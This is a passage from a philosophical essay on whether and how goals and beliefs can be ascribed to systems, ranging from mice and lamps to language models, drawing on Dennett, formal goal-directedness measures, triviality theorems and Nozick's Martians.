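In one version, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for getting cheese, and a mouse that wanders at random does as well as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, by this measure, every system is goal-directed towards anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect, which seems to contradict this conclusion. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in this case, so all mice are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese.

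This reply depends on reading the score as a mark out of a maximum. If it is an amount of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intended, then 0 means that the observer has no evidence that the mouse wants cheese, whatever the maximum is. The measure does, however, miss some successful predictions. A hungry mouse may search an empty grid corner by corner, and an observer who thinks that it is looking for cheese can predict which corner it will try next. This success does not raise the score, because the score depends on the actual chance of finding cheese, which is zero. Dennett's method can account for the search because it ascribes beliefs as well as desires, and the mouse may falsely believe that there is cheese to find.

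In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer models the situation. If only the final result matters, the mouse scores 0 under the definition, because no policy does better than any other. If the observer counts falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for the goal of falling in from the left. They are right that the answer depends on which outcomes the observer lists, but an observer who sticks to one list will get one answer.

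Their most difficult objection is about how finely an observer should describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese immediately or to claim it now and eat it later. All these goals lead to the same prediction in the simple grid, so they get the same score.

An observer can separate some of the possible goals by finding a situation in which they would lead to different behaviour. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and then decides to do it without getting injured. She still goes on practice runs, but now increases their length gradually. An experimenter could likewise swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse beforehand to see whether it still goes for the cheese. No series of tests will reduce the possible goals to one,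 because an observer can always add another condition to a goal. Scientists face the same difficulty with any hypothesis, but they can still rule out a great many.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect an end only through a certain means, the system scores at least as high for the means as for the end. For example, if the mouse's choice affects its hunger only by determining whether it gets the cheese, it will score at least as high for getting the cheese as for relieving its hunger. An observer who looks for the highest score may therefore never identify relieving hunger as the mouse's goal.

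They also ran an experiment with a system they had built to pursue a known goal, which was to cross a windy grid and reach a target without going over a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the system's score for reaching it fell, since a bigger target is easier to reach by accident. But when they searched for the goal that best predicted its behaviour, the score stayed high, because the system always headed for the nearest target squares and so seemed to have only those as its goal.

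The most predictive goal was therefore narrower than the one they had used to build the system. If predictive success is only evidence of a goal, the evidence here was misleading. An interpretationist could reply that the best interpretation must also cover what the system would do in other situations, such as when something blocks the nearest squares. That is reasonable, but it means an observer can't identify the goal from how well it predicts behaviour in one setting. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that true goals might be those that keep predicting well when circumstances change.

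Rajcic and Søgaard's final version of the story adds a second mouse. The two mice choose at the same moment, and each can see which way the other is going. The measure relies on a diagram of causes in which nothing can be its own cause, even indirectly, but here each mouse's choice influences the other's, which makes a circle. Even if one mouse goes first, the other has to interpret what it sees. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they require extra assumptions, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially. This seriously limits how well goals can be measured in practice in a crowded environment. It doesn't show that the mice have no goals, or that an observer couldn't predict their behaviour well by ascribing goals to them.

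Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and several interpretations may fit equally well. They also think that looking for goals in a system's internal states has its own problems. They propose studying how systems behave in realistic simulations, where researchers could look for features such as persistence without ascribing mental states.

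Their premise is more convincing than their conclusion. Dennett would agree that the measure is about fit, but he treats how well a goal ascription fits as an objective fact. Once an observer has chosen the options, outcomes and candidate goals, how well a goal predicts the mouse's behaviour no longer depends on the observer. But the observer still has to make those choices, and the path on which the triangle changed balloons shows how much can depend on them. Simulations would not remove the need to choose, because a researcher who calls a system persistent has to say what it is persisting in.

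*The Veto Variable* (2026) briefly answers the general worry that goals are a matter of interpretation. It argues that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to a stated set of candidate objectives. This is an advantage over informal ascriptions, because other people can see which candidates an observer left out and try adding them. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they are willing to treat the measures as useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions.

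### Unable or unwilling?

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might turn towards the cheese only 60% of the time, however much it wants the cheese. It would score 0.02, barely more than a mouse that doesn't care about the cheese.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, had already proposed a way to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use whatever abilities one has in pursuit of a given goal. Their score compares how well a system does with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities, and sets the result of acting at random to zero:

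goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

If tests of the mouse's sense of smell show that it can do no better than 60%, its score is 1, which makes it fully goal-directed on this measure. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the approach could in theory help with the black hole, and with another of their examples, a stone that craves cheese but can't move. For the stone, the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems more appropriate for a stone than any number would be.

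Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from a set of three, four or five blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, but the model wasn't told the heights. It could ask for measurements, which were noisy, and the instructions explained that taking several could improve its estimate.

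To measure each model's ability, the researchers had it separately estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the two blocks it judged tallest. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If the simulated builder averaged 17 centimetres and the model 16.5, the model would score 0.75.

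Three other tasks worked on the same principle. In one, the model was given the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the program occasionally replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last combined building with measuring.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued the task without taking them.

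The scores also differed from ordinary measures of performance. No model built the two towers perfectly in the task with interruptions, but the two leading models scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o got lower scores because they were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models at the larger task.

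The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a different kind of test, which measured how willing a model was to rebuild a tower after it fell. This consistency is some evidence that the score reflects something about the models and not just about one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what it was capable of.

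All of this depends on measuring the models' abilities correctly. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model can work out how the smaller tasks fit together, and that a short task demands less commitment than a long one. If a model doesn't try hard at the short task either, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. They found that the models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach the larger tasks, though for three of the four tasks the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model came up with might not be the best.

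A more basic limitation is that the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that companies may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing the goal of a tall tower weakly, or it may be efficiently pursuing a different goal, such as building a fairly tall tower quickly. To decide between these interpretations, an observer would have to test which better predicts when the model stops measuring.

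*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a system's mistakes can reveal an unexpected goal. The researchers cite Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms as one reason to look beyond behaviour. They instructed a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a particular square on a grid. The model chose worse moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. An observer would expect these results if the model was trying to reach the square and had limited ability.

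The researchers then added a key and a locked door. The model collected the key, opened the door and reached the square every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

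The goal of reaching the square still predicts most of the model's moves, since 97% of them were the best available. An observer who ascribed only that goal would treat the rest as errors. One who also ascribed some attraction to keys could predict the direction of many of those errors. The second observer has a better description, and could discover this only by comparing it with the first observer's.

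Arghal and colleagues also tried to allow for false beliefs, which the example of the missing cheese showed to be necessary. They used the model's internal activity to reconstruct the grid as the model might represent it, then checked its moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

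That may be true, but the reconstructed map was not a better guide to the model's behaviour overall. About 87% of the model's moves were right for the real grid, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed one. The figure of 57.9% also needs a comparison, because the model had only four possible moves and some of its mistakes would have suited an inaccurate map by luck. A useful one would be the share of mistakes that suited a map with errors of the same size in random places.

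## Can a goal be found for any behaviour whatever?

Dennett made the lectern look rational by choosing a belief and a desire to suit what it did. Mathematicians and philosophers have shown that this method works on almost anything. This raises the *triviality problem*: if every possible behaviour fits some goal, an observer learns nothing about a fox by finding a goal that fits its behaviour.

Any behaviour fits the goal of a system that values all outcomes equally. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the study of how to work out a system's goal from its behaviour. Researchers in this field usually state the goal as a *reward function*, a rule that scores each situation the system might get into. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy, or rule for choosing actions,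 optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If a mouse scores zero whatever it does, then running to the cheese, fleeing from it and falling asleep are all optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such reward functions "just silly", and the study notes *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* record that Ng and Russell pointed out the problem themselves.

A reward of zero fits every behaviour because it rules none out. An observer could therefore require a goal that the system's actual behaviour serves better than any other behaviour would. Almost any behaviour can meet this requirement too.

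### A world made for a lamp

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine an observer who knows a system's entire policy, including what it would do after inputs it has never received. The observer pairs the system with an imaginary world, called a *teleo-environment*. At each step, this world receives the system's output and sends back a new input. It also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system doesn't receive. The system's goal is to make success happen at least once, and a policy is optimal if no other policy is more likely to achieve this. The imaginary world represents what the system believes as well as what it wants, so it need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

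The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, proves that a policy is *uniquely* optimal for some such world if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it involves no randomness. The proof includes a method for building that world.

The method is easy to follow for a device with two inputs and two outputs. Take a bedside lamp with a button. At each step, somebody either presses the button or doesn't, and the lamp is either lit or dark. It starts dark, and each press changes it at the next step. To give this lamp a goal, the observer imagines a world with these rules:

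1. At each step, a press and no press are equally likely.
2. At each step, success has a three in four chance of occurring.
3. If the lamp ever does anything that the actual lamp would not have done, success can never occur after that step.

The real lamp has a chance of success at every step, for ever, so it is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy has some chance of departing from the real lamp's behaviour before it succeeds. The table shows how four other lamps would do in this world.

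| Lamp | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The actual lamp | 100% |
| Ignores the second press if the first two steps both bring a press, but is otherwise normal | 99.6% |
| Never lights | 96.4% |
| Lights or stays dark at random | 85.7% |
| Always lit | 75% |

The always-lit lamp breaks the rules at the first step, so it has only one chance of success. The slightly faulty lamp fails only if the first two steps both bring a press and none of the first three brings success. This happens one time in 256, so the faulty lamp is still worse than the actual lamp.

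If success were certain at some step in the imaginary world, what the lamp did afterwards wouldn't matter, and its actual behaviour would no longer be the only optimal one. The same would be true if some sequence of presses could never happen, because the lamp's response to it wouldn't matter. But the figure of three in four is arbitrary, and any chance strictly between zero and one would do.

No random policy can be uniquely optimal, because its chance of success is an average of the chances of the deterministic policies it mixes. A mouse that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn can't do better than both a mouse that always goes left and one that always goes right. Random systems still have trivial goals, because every policy is equally good when success is impossible.

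In ordinary language, the observer has said that the lamp wants to succeed and believes it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent's behaviour in this way would ever be useful. They call their result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because one might have expected agents to behave in a distinctive way that an observer could test for. They name *Agents and Devices*, by Orseau and colleagues, as an approach that has to meet this challenge. Orseau and colleagues do have an answer, because they fix the candidate goals and their weights before looking at the behaviour.

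Such an answer needs a way to tell which ascriptions are better or more natural. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks one, and so can't express Dennett's idea that the intentional stance works much better on some systems than on others. The framework also ignores how a belief is formulated. Someone may think that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever having thought that the number of biscuits squared is 49, but the framework treats the two beliefs as the same. It covers only systems that act in separate steps and have finitely many inputs and outputs, and only goals of making something happen at least once.

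They suspect that a better account would consider a system's limitations. Their example is a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits, who wants to leave at the second exit but can't remember whether she has passed any. If she always turns off, she leaves at the first exit, and if she always drives on, she never leaves. Among policies that need no memory, the only optimal one is to toss a coin at every exit, which gives her a one in four chance of success. An observer who knows about her poor memory can therefore explain behaviour that no goal would specify for a driver with perfect recall. But if the observer also considers policies that require a memory, the theorem applies again.

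The theorem is less damaging to prediction than it first appears, because finding a goal that fits known behaviour is trivial, but finding one that predicts what happens next is not. To build the lamp's imaginary world, the observer must already know what the lamp would do in every situation, so the observer learns nothing new from the resulting goal. Suppose an observer has watched the lamp for only ten steps. One imaginary world suits a lamp that will keep working normally, and another suits a lamp that will stay dark from the eleventh step onwards. Both fit the ten steps perfectly, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

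### The mouse that hates cheese

An observer who doesn't assume that a system is rational can also ascribe very different goals to it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) divide any explanation of a policy into a reward function and a *planner*, which is a rule for turning rewards into behaviour. A rational planner selects the behaviour with the highest expected reward, and an anti-rational planner selects the behaviour with the lowest.

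A mouse that always turns towards the cheese may score cheese as 1 and choose rationally, or score it as −1 and choose anti-rationally, always doing what it expects to be worst. These explanations predict the same turns in every possible grid, so an experimenter can't tell them apart by moving the cheese or blocking the path. In a third explanation, the mouse has no goal. It scores everything as zero, and its planner produces the mouse's actual policy regardless of rewards.

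Armstrong and Mindermann found that the cheese-hating mouse is about as simple an explanation as the rational one, though most people would call it needlessly complicated. They measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, turns the rational explanation into the anti-rational one, so the programs differ in length by only a few symbols, however complicated the mouse is. Even this small difference depends on the programming language, because a language might have a shorter command for finding the lowest number than for finding the highest.

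A goal-based explanation can never be much simpler than one without a goal. Suppose the shortest program for predicting the mouse works by calculating how to get cheese. An observer can keep the whole program but describe its result as merely "what the mouse does", which again adds only a few symbols.

A preference for shorter descriptions helps rule out contrived goals for a program that plays go. A world tailored to the program's moves would take as long to describe as the moves themselves, so the preference favours the goal of winning. It helps less with the lamp, because "light up after every other press" is a short description whether the observer treats it as a rule or as a goal.

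Interpretationists have a natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann. If wanting cheese partly *consists* in tending to do what gets cheese, no mouse can hate cheese but always do its best to reach it. Davidson's principle of charity rules out such a mouse from the start, as does Lewis's requirement that a person's beliefs and desires give them good reasons for what they do. Dennett's recipe also begins by assuming rationality.

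Inner-state realists can't use this reply so easily, because they think that what the mouse wants is a further fact about what is inside it. Looking inside may not be enough to settle that fact. If they found a mechanism that assigned −1 to cheese and then chose the option with the lowest number, they would probably conclude that the number measured cost. Engineers write some programs to maximise a reward and others to minimise a cost, and nobody thinks these programs have opposite aims. Realists need to explain what makes an internal state a desire for cheese rather than an aversion to it, perhaps by appealing to the state's role in learning.

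Both explanations predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, but someone who wanted to help the mouse would give it cheese under one and take the cheese away under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer must add assumptions about how goals and behaviour are related, and that no amount of observation can supply them.

### Other ways to measure belief

Ascribing beliefs raises a milder version of the same problem. *Representation theorems* in decision theory show that if a person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, the person can be described as maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible results have the highest average value, weighted by their probabilities. The fact that this description fits doesn't prove that the person has degrees of belief that work like probabilities.

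The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that this doesn't follow, because another description fits the same preferences. Suppose Anna gives rain a probability of 0.5. Zynda multiplies every probability by nine and adds one, so that degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 and Anna's belief in rain is 5.5. The observer then says that she subtracts one and divides by nine before multiplying by the value of each result. She makes the same choices on either description. But the new numbers don't work like probabilities, because her beliefs in rain and in no rain add up to 11 instead of 10, the number for certainty.

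*Realism and representations in decision theory* builds on this example and asks whether such descriptions are different psychological models or different notations for the same one. Zynda's alternative looks like a different notation. Anyone can convert one set of numbers into the other, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it is hard to see what about Anna could make only one set correct. A realist can accept this and still hold that her degrees of belief are real, just as temperature is real although it has several scales.

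The lamp's goals are harder to dismiss in this way. McGregor and colleagues point out that the alternatives in the classic theorems are related by fairly simple transformations, while the imaginary worlds that fit a single policy can be of very different kinds. One world for the lamp might contain a person who needs light to read, and another might contain only a rule against departing from its usual behaviour, so believing in one is different from believing in the other, not just another way of writing down the same belief.

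### The rock and the wall

Philosophers had already argued over a similar problem about computers. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine with a list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because its temperature and its atoms are always changing. An observer can therefore label its condition A in the first and third minutes, and B in the second and fourth. Under these labels, the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the automaton.

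In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because a wall has so many molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of the program. He concluded that something is a computer only relative to an observer who interprets it as one.

David Chalmers answered Putnam in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do, but a program also specifies what *would* have happened in other circumstances. If someone had typed a different letter into a real word processor, a different letter would have appeared on the screen, but nothing similar is true of the wall.

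Chalmers recognised that this reply wasn't quite enough. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with several settings could meet the requirement for simple automata, even though it did nothing that anyone would call computing. He therefore proposed that each state of a program should have several parts, which must match separate parts of the object and affect each other in the way the program specifies. A rock is extremely unlikely to meet this condition for any complicated program.

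The lamp's goal passes the test that Putnam's labels fail, because it fits what the lamp would do as well as what it actually does. A policy includes the lamp's response to every possible series of presses, and the imaginary world fits all of those responses. McGregor and colleagues freely invent the world around the lamp, but they don't reinterpret what happens inside it, as Putnam does with the rock.

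Counterfactual tests are still useful to an observer who doesn't yet know the system's policy. If the observer has said in advance that a fox wants a rabbit, blocking the fox's path can prove the observer wrong. But once the observer knows everything the fox would do, further tests of its behaviour can't help to choose between the remaining goals, which will include one tailored to fit that behaviour.

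### Keeping the world real

The obvious response is to let the observer ascribe only goals that concern the system's real surroundings, not an invented world. The lamp stands in a bedroom where nothing forbids it to behave differently, so the observer could no longer ascribe to it the strange belief about losing all hope of success.

Under this restriction, an observer assumes that every system knows its real surroundings, and so can't describe a system that is wrong about the world. A mouse may search a grid for cheese that isn't there, and McCarthy's thermostat "thinks" that the room is hot when someone holds a candle under it. McGregor and colleagues leave out the real environment for a similar reason, since they want to include systems that believe they are somewhere quite different.

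It also does not rule out goals tailored to the behaviour. An observer can say that the lamp wants the bedroom to be lit after an odd number of presses and dark after an even number. This goal concerns the real room, and only the lamp's actual behaviour fully achieves it. To exclude it, the observer must decide that some outcomes are too contrived to count as goals, and no fact about the room settles which ones are.

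Even without contrived goals, several goals will usually fit a system's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour in a known environment doesn't identify a system's reward function. They show that if a system's choices are partly random in a specified way, an observer can work out its rewards by seeing it pursue them in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience. Their result gives mathematical support to the common-sense method of watching an animal in more than one place. But the observer has to assume that the rewards stay the same when the surroundings change, and has to know how the system turns rewards into choices, including whether it tends to choose the more rewarding options or the less rewarding ones.

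The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the *free energy principle* to explain the brain. It describes a system's internal states as if they were estimates of what is happening outside, which the system keeps adjusting to reduce the mismatch with its inputs. Researchers usually derive these estimates from the system's actual or typical environment, so they can't invent a world as freely as McGregor and colleagues do. But a real environment still leaves a lot open. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, point out that even simple feedback systems fit this description, although the observer supplies the model of the world and nothing in the system implements it.

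Braitenberg vehicles are small carts whose light sensors may only control the speed of the wheels. If each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, a light on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, and the cart swings towards the light. Two wires are enough to explain this movement, even though the cart looks as if it wants to reach the light. Taking the cart's real environment into account limits what an observer can say it believes, but doesn't settle whether it believes anything.

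### Looking inside the machine

An observer could make all the ascriptions so far without considering what happens inside the system. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, set a harder test. The observer must assign each internal state of a machine a belief, which consists of probabilities for hypotheses about the outside world. When an input moves the machine from one internal state to another, the new state's belief must be the old state's belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule. They call an interpretation that passes this test *consistent*.

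One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. The coin is biased and lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that the bias is towards heads, and each tail halves them. The observer can therefore interpret a reading of 3 as the belief that the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin is biased towards heads, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the next toss is a head, the counter moves to 4 and the odds become 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

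But another observer may suppose that the coin lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time. Each head now triples the odds, so a reading of 3 means odds of 27 to 1, and a reading of 4 means 81 to 1. This interpretation is just as consistent. Virgo and colleagues accept that nobody can choose between such interpretations by studying the machine's internal workings alone. They suggest that its history might help, for example if a designer intended one of the interpretations or if evolution selected for it. Their suggestion resembles Dretske's appeal to a state's function.

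Every machine also has a trivial interpretation, in which there is only one hypothesis and the machine always believes it, and some machines have no other kind. If any internal state can follow any other, whatever the input, then all the states must carry the same belief, because Bayes' rule allows only one new belief after each input. This is true however unlikely the changes are, so the counter would lose all its interesting interpretations if it had even a one in a billion chance of jumping to an arbitrary number. This condition seems too strict for brains and other noisy systems, and Virgo and colleagues leave approximate reasoning for future work.

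Because a reasoner with no goals isn't yet an agent, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add actions and rewards in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which a system must act though it can't see the full state of the world.) For a machine to be an agent on their definition, its beliefs must update consistently, and it must always output the best action given those beliefs and some reward function. They present this as one example of how to define an agent and don't claim that all agents are rational.

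The bedside lamp passes even this test. Let the dark state stand for the belief that the number of presses is even, and the lit state for the belief that it is odd. Each press switches both the lamp's state and whether the number is even or odd, so the belief is always correct. If the reward is 1 when the lamp is lit and the number is odd, or dark and the number is even, and 0 otherwise, the lamp always takes the best action.

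An observer can do the same for any deterministic machine of this kind. The observer imagines something hidden in the world that changes exactly as the machine's internal state changes, treats the machine as always certain about it, and rewards the machine for whatever it does. Biehl and Virgo's framework allows this because the hidden thing doesn't have to exist outside the interpretation. Looking inside the machine rules out many interpretations, but the observer can still find one.

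Consistency over time is even easier to achieve when the observer looks only at behaviour. McGregor and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for one imaginary world, then after any possible series of inputs and outputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system always behaves as if it has not yet succeeded, because nothing it does after success can matter. So the lamp's tailored goal automatically passes the test of consistency over time.

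### Which licences survive?

These results barely weaken the practical case for using goals to predict behaviour. A trapper who predicts a fox by supposing that it is hungry needs only one ascription that works, even if a mathematician can also describe the fox as obeying a secret rule. But as the cheese-hating mouse shows, an ascription that is good enough for predicting a system may not be good enough for deciding what would benefit it.

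This is a bigger problem for the evidential licence. A fever is evidence of infection only because healthy people seldom have one. By contrast, some goal will fit any system, whether or not it really has goals, so the existence of a goal that fits is no evidence that the system has one. If an observer chooses a goal in advance and it predicts the behaviour, that can still be evidence, because most goals chosen in advance would have failed. But this evidence can't show which of two equally predictive goals the system has. An inner-state realist who wants to conclude that the mouse likes cheese must add an assumption about how desires lead to behaviour, and defend it on other grounds.

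The simplest form of the constitutive licence fails, because if having a goal were only a matter of behaving in a way that some goal fits, lamps would have goals, and each lamp would have many incompatible ones. Dennett's version is stronger. It requires reliable predictions that the observer couldn't easily have made otherwise, and goals tailored to fit the behaviour provide none. He excludes the lectern for this reason, which also applies to the lamp and its imaginary world.

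However, Dennett needs some restriction on which beliefs and goals an observer may ascribe, and most restrictions require the observer to make a choice. How simple an ascription is depends on the language used to state it, and an observer who appeals to the real environment must decide which outcomes count as goals. Charity excludes the cheese-hating mouse only if the observer has already accepted charity. Once the observer has made these choices, how well a goal ascription predicts behaviour is an objective matter. An interpretationist who says that the mouse objectively wants cheese must also explain why those choices are the right ones.

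## Would a cleverer observer find no goals at all?

Dennett refused to count the lectern as an intentional system because everyone could already predict, without ascribing beliefs to it, that it would stay put. By the same reasoning, an observer who could already predict everything a person would do would gain nothing by ascribing beliefs and goals to her, and so would seem to have the same reason to exclude her.

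Dennett credits this objection to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that people are to them what thermostats are to clever engineers. The Martians see Wall Street as vast numbers of particles rather than as brokers and sell orders. They know physics so well that they can predict, days in advance, the ink marks on the paper tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They can predict every human movement from the physical stance, without needing to consider what anyone wants. If a system has beliefs only when an observer needs the intentional stance to predict it, then people have beliefs relative to each other but none relative to the Martians.

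Dennett thought it would be intolerable if something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. He admitted that he had sometimes encouraged this view. In 1971, he had written that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies" of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. Ten years later, he wanted to discourage the idea that belief is relative to the observer, and he used the Martians to explain why.

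### Five hundred shares

Dennett replies that the Martians are free to ignore the intentional stance, but that it is an objective fact that the stance would work on us if they took it. He concludes that Martians who never take it miss something real about us.

Dennett's example is a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But he could have used his other hand or different words, or someone else could have made the call, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that all these movements would have amounted to the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett compares them to someone who knows a lot about one particular spark plug but doesn't understand what an engine is, because they don't realise that many different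 devices could do the plug's job.

But the Martians could find this pattern. They know enough physics to calculate what would have happened if the broker's fingers had moved differently, and could repeat this for millions of other movements. They would find a large class of movements with the same effect on the market, and could give that class a name. Dennett could reply that they would then be ascribing beliefs and desires under another name. He argued in 1971 that it makes no difference to a prediction whether the observer ascribes beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots".

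An inner-state realist can accept the example and still reject Dennett's conclusion. If the broker's belief that the shares will rise is a state of his brain, the Martians already track it, along with everything else in his head. They may not know that it is a belief, or that other brokers have the same one, but their calculations include it. So missing the generalisation means missing the belief only if believing consists in fitting the pattern, which is what Dennett was trying to prove.

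Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, thinks Dennett's reply is right but gives him only half of what he needs, because it applies equally well to chemistry. Iron can rust through countless slightly different movements of its atoms, so Martians who thought only about particles would miss oxidation too. This comparison helps Dennett, because few people would conclude that oxidation depends on who is observing it. But it also shows that an observer can miss a real generalisation that has nothing to do with minds.

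Maraguat notes that a critic could accept that the patterns are objective but deny that the things that fit them have real intentions. He wants Dennett to reply that physical descriptions are no more objective than intentional ones, because they also group events that differ in detail. That would remove one reason for treating beliefs as second-rate. But it wouldn't show that the broker has beliefs, since a critic could agree that all descriptions group events and still think that the intentional description mislabels them.

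### Mrs Gardner's telephone call

Dennett next imagines a contest between a Martian and a human, whom he calls the Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen and hear her repeat that her husband is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to buy a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

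The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate far more to reach it. For example, it has to work out that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away, because otherwise it would hit another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction and has no physical calculation showing that the person who gets out to buy the wine will get back in. Dennett says the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who had never heard of beliefs and desires.

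Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so it already treats the Earthling as someone who makes predictions and wants to win, and it is unclear why it would not see Mr and Mrs Gardner the same way. To fix this, Dennett suggests that the Earthling might learn the Martian language and compete in disguise, and that the Martians might be too prejudiced against other species to suspect that humans have minds.

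In a footnote, Dennett discusses another difficulty, raised by someone in his audience at Oxford. The Martian can predict both the car and the Earthling, so it would know in advance what the Earthling was going to say and wouldn't be surprised to hear it. Dennett agreed, but he thought the Martian would still be baffled. As it wrote down its calculations, it would see the Earthling's prediction appear word by word, as if on a Ouija board, and it wouldn't understand how a mechanism with so little information about the car's journey could produce a true sentence about it.

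The Martian would have something to explain, but it might not need beliefs to explain it. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, replace the car with a rock rolling down a rugged slope that has a line painted across it halfway down. The Earthling sees nothing for the rock to get stuck on, and predicts that it will cross the line on its way to the bottom. A Martian who could predict only by calculating the rock's path from each moment to the next would find this just as miraculous, because the Earthling doesn't know the exact shape of the rock or the slope. But the Martian hasn't missed any goals, because the rock has none.

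McGregor and Chrisley conclude that Dennett has arbitrarily limited how the Martian can reason. If the Martian could also reason from where the rock will end up to what must happen on the way, the mystery would disappear. It could use a similar method on Mr Gardner, calculating what would have happened in heavier traffic or at a different junction, and discover that most of these details make no difference to whether he gets home. It could also trace the telephone call back to his brain and find the physical causes of both the call and the journey. The Martian would then see that the small amount of information the Earthling had was the part that mattered.

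Mr Gardner still differs from the rock. He will probably try another wine shop if the first is closed, and he will find a different route if the road is blocked, whereas a rock that meets a wall stays there. Bennett requires Mr Gardner's kind of flexibility for ascribing a goal. The contest would be more convincing if Dennett's Earthling had predicted that Mr Gardner would get hold of some wine *somehow*. To explain this, a Martian would have to describe a system that varies its behaviour in whatever way brings about one result. That is close to our minimal definition of a goal, though an inner-state realist will want to know what in Mr Gardner's head makes him behave this way.

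### Can the Martians do without beliefs of their own?

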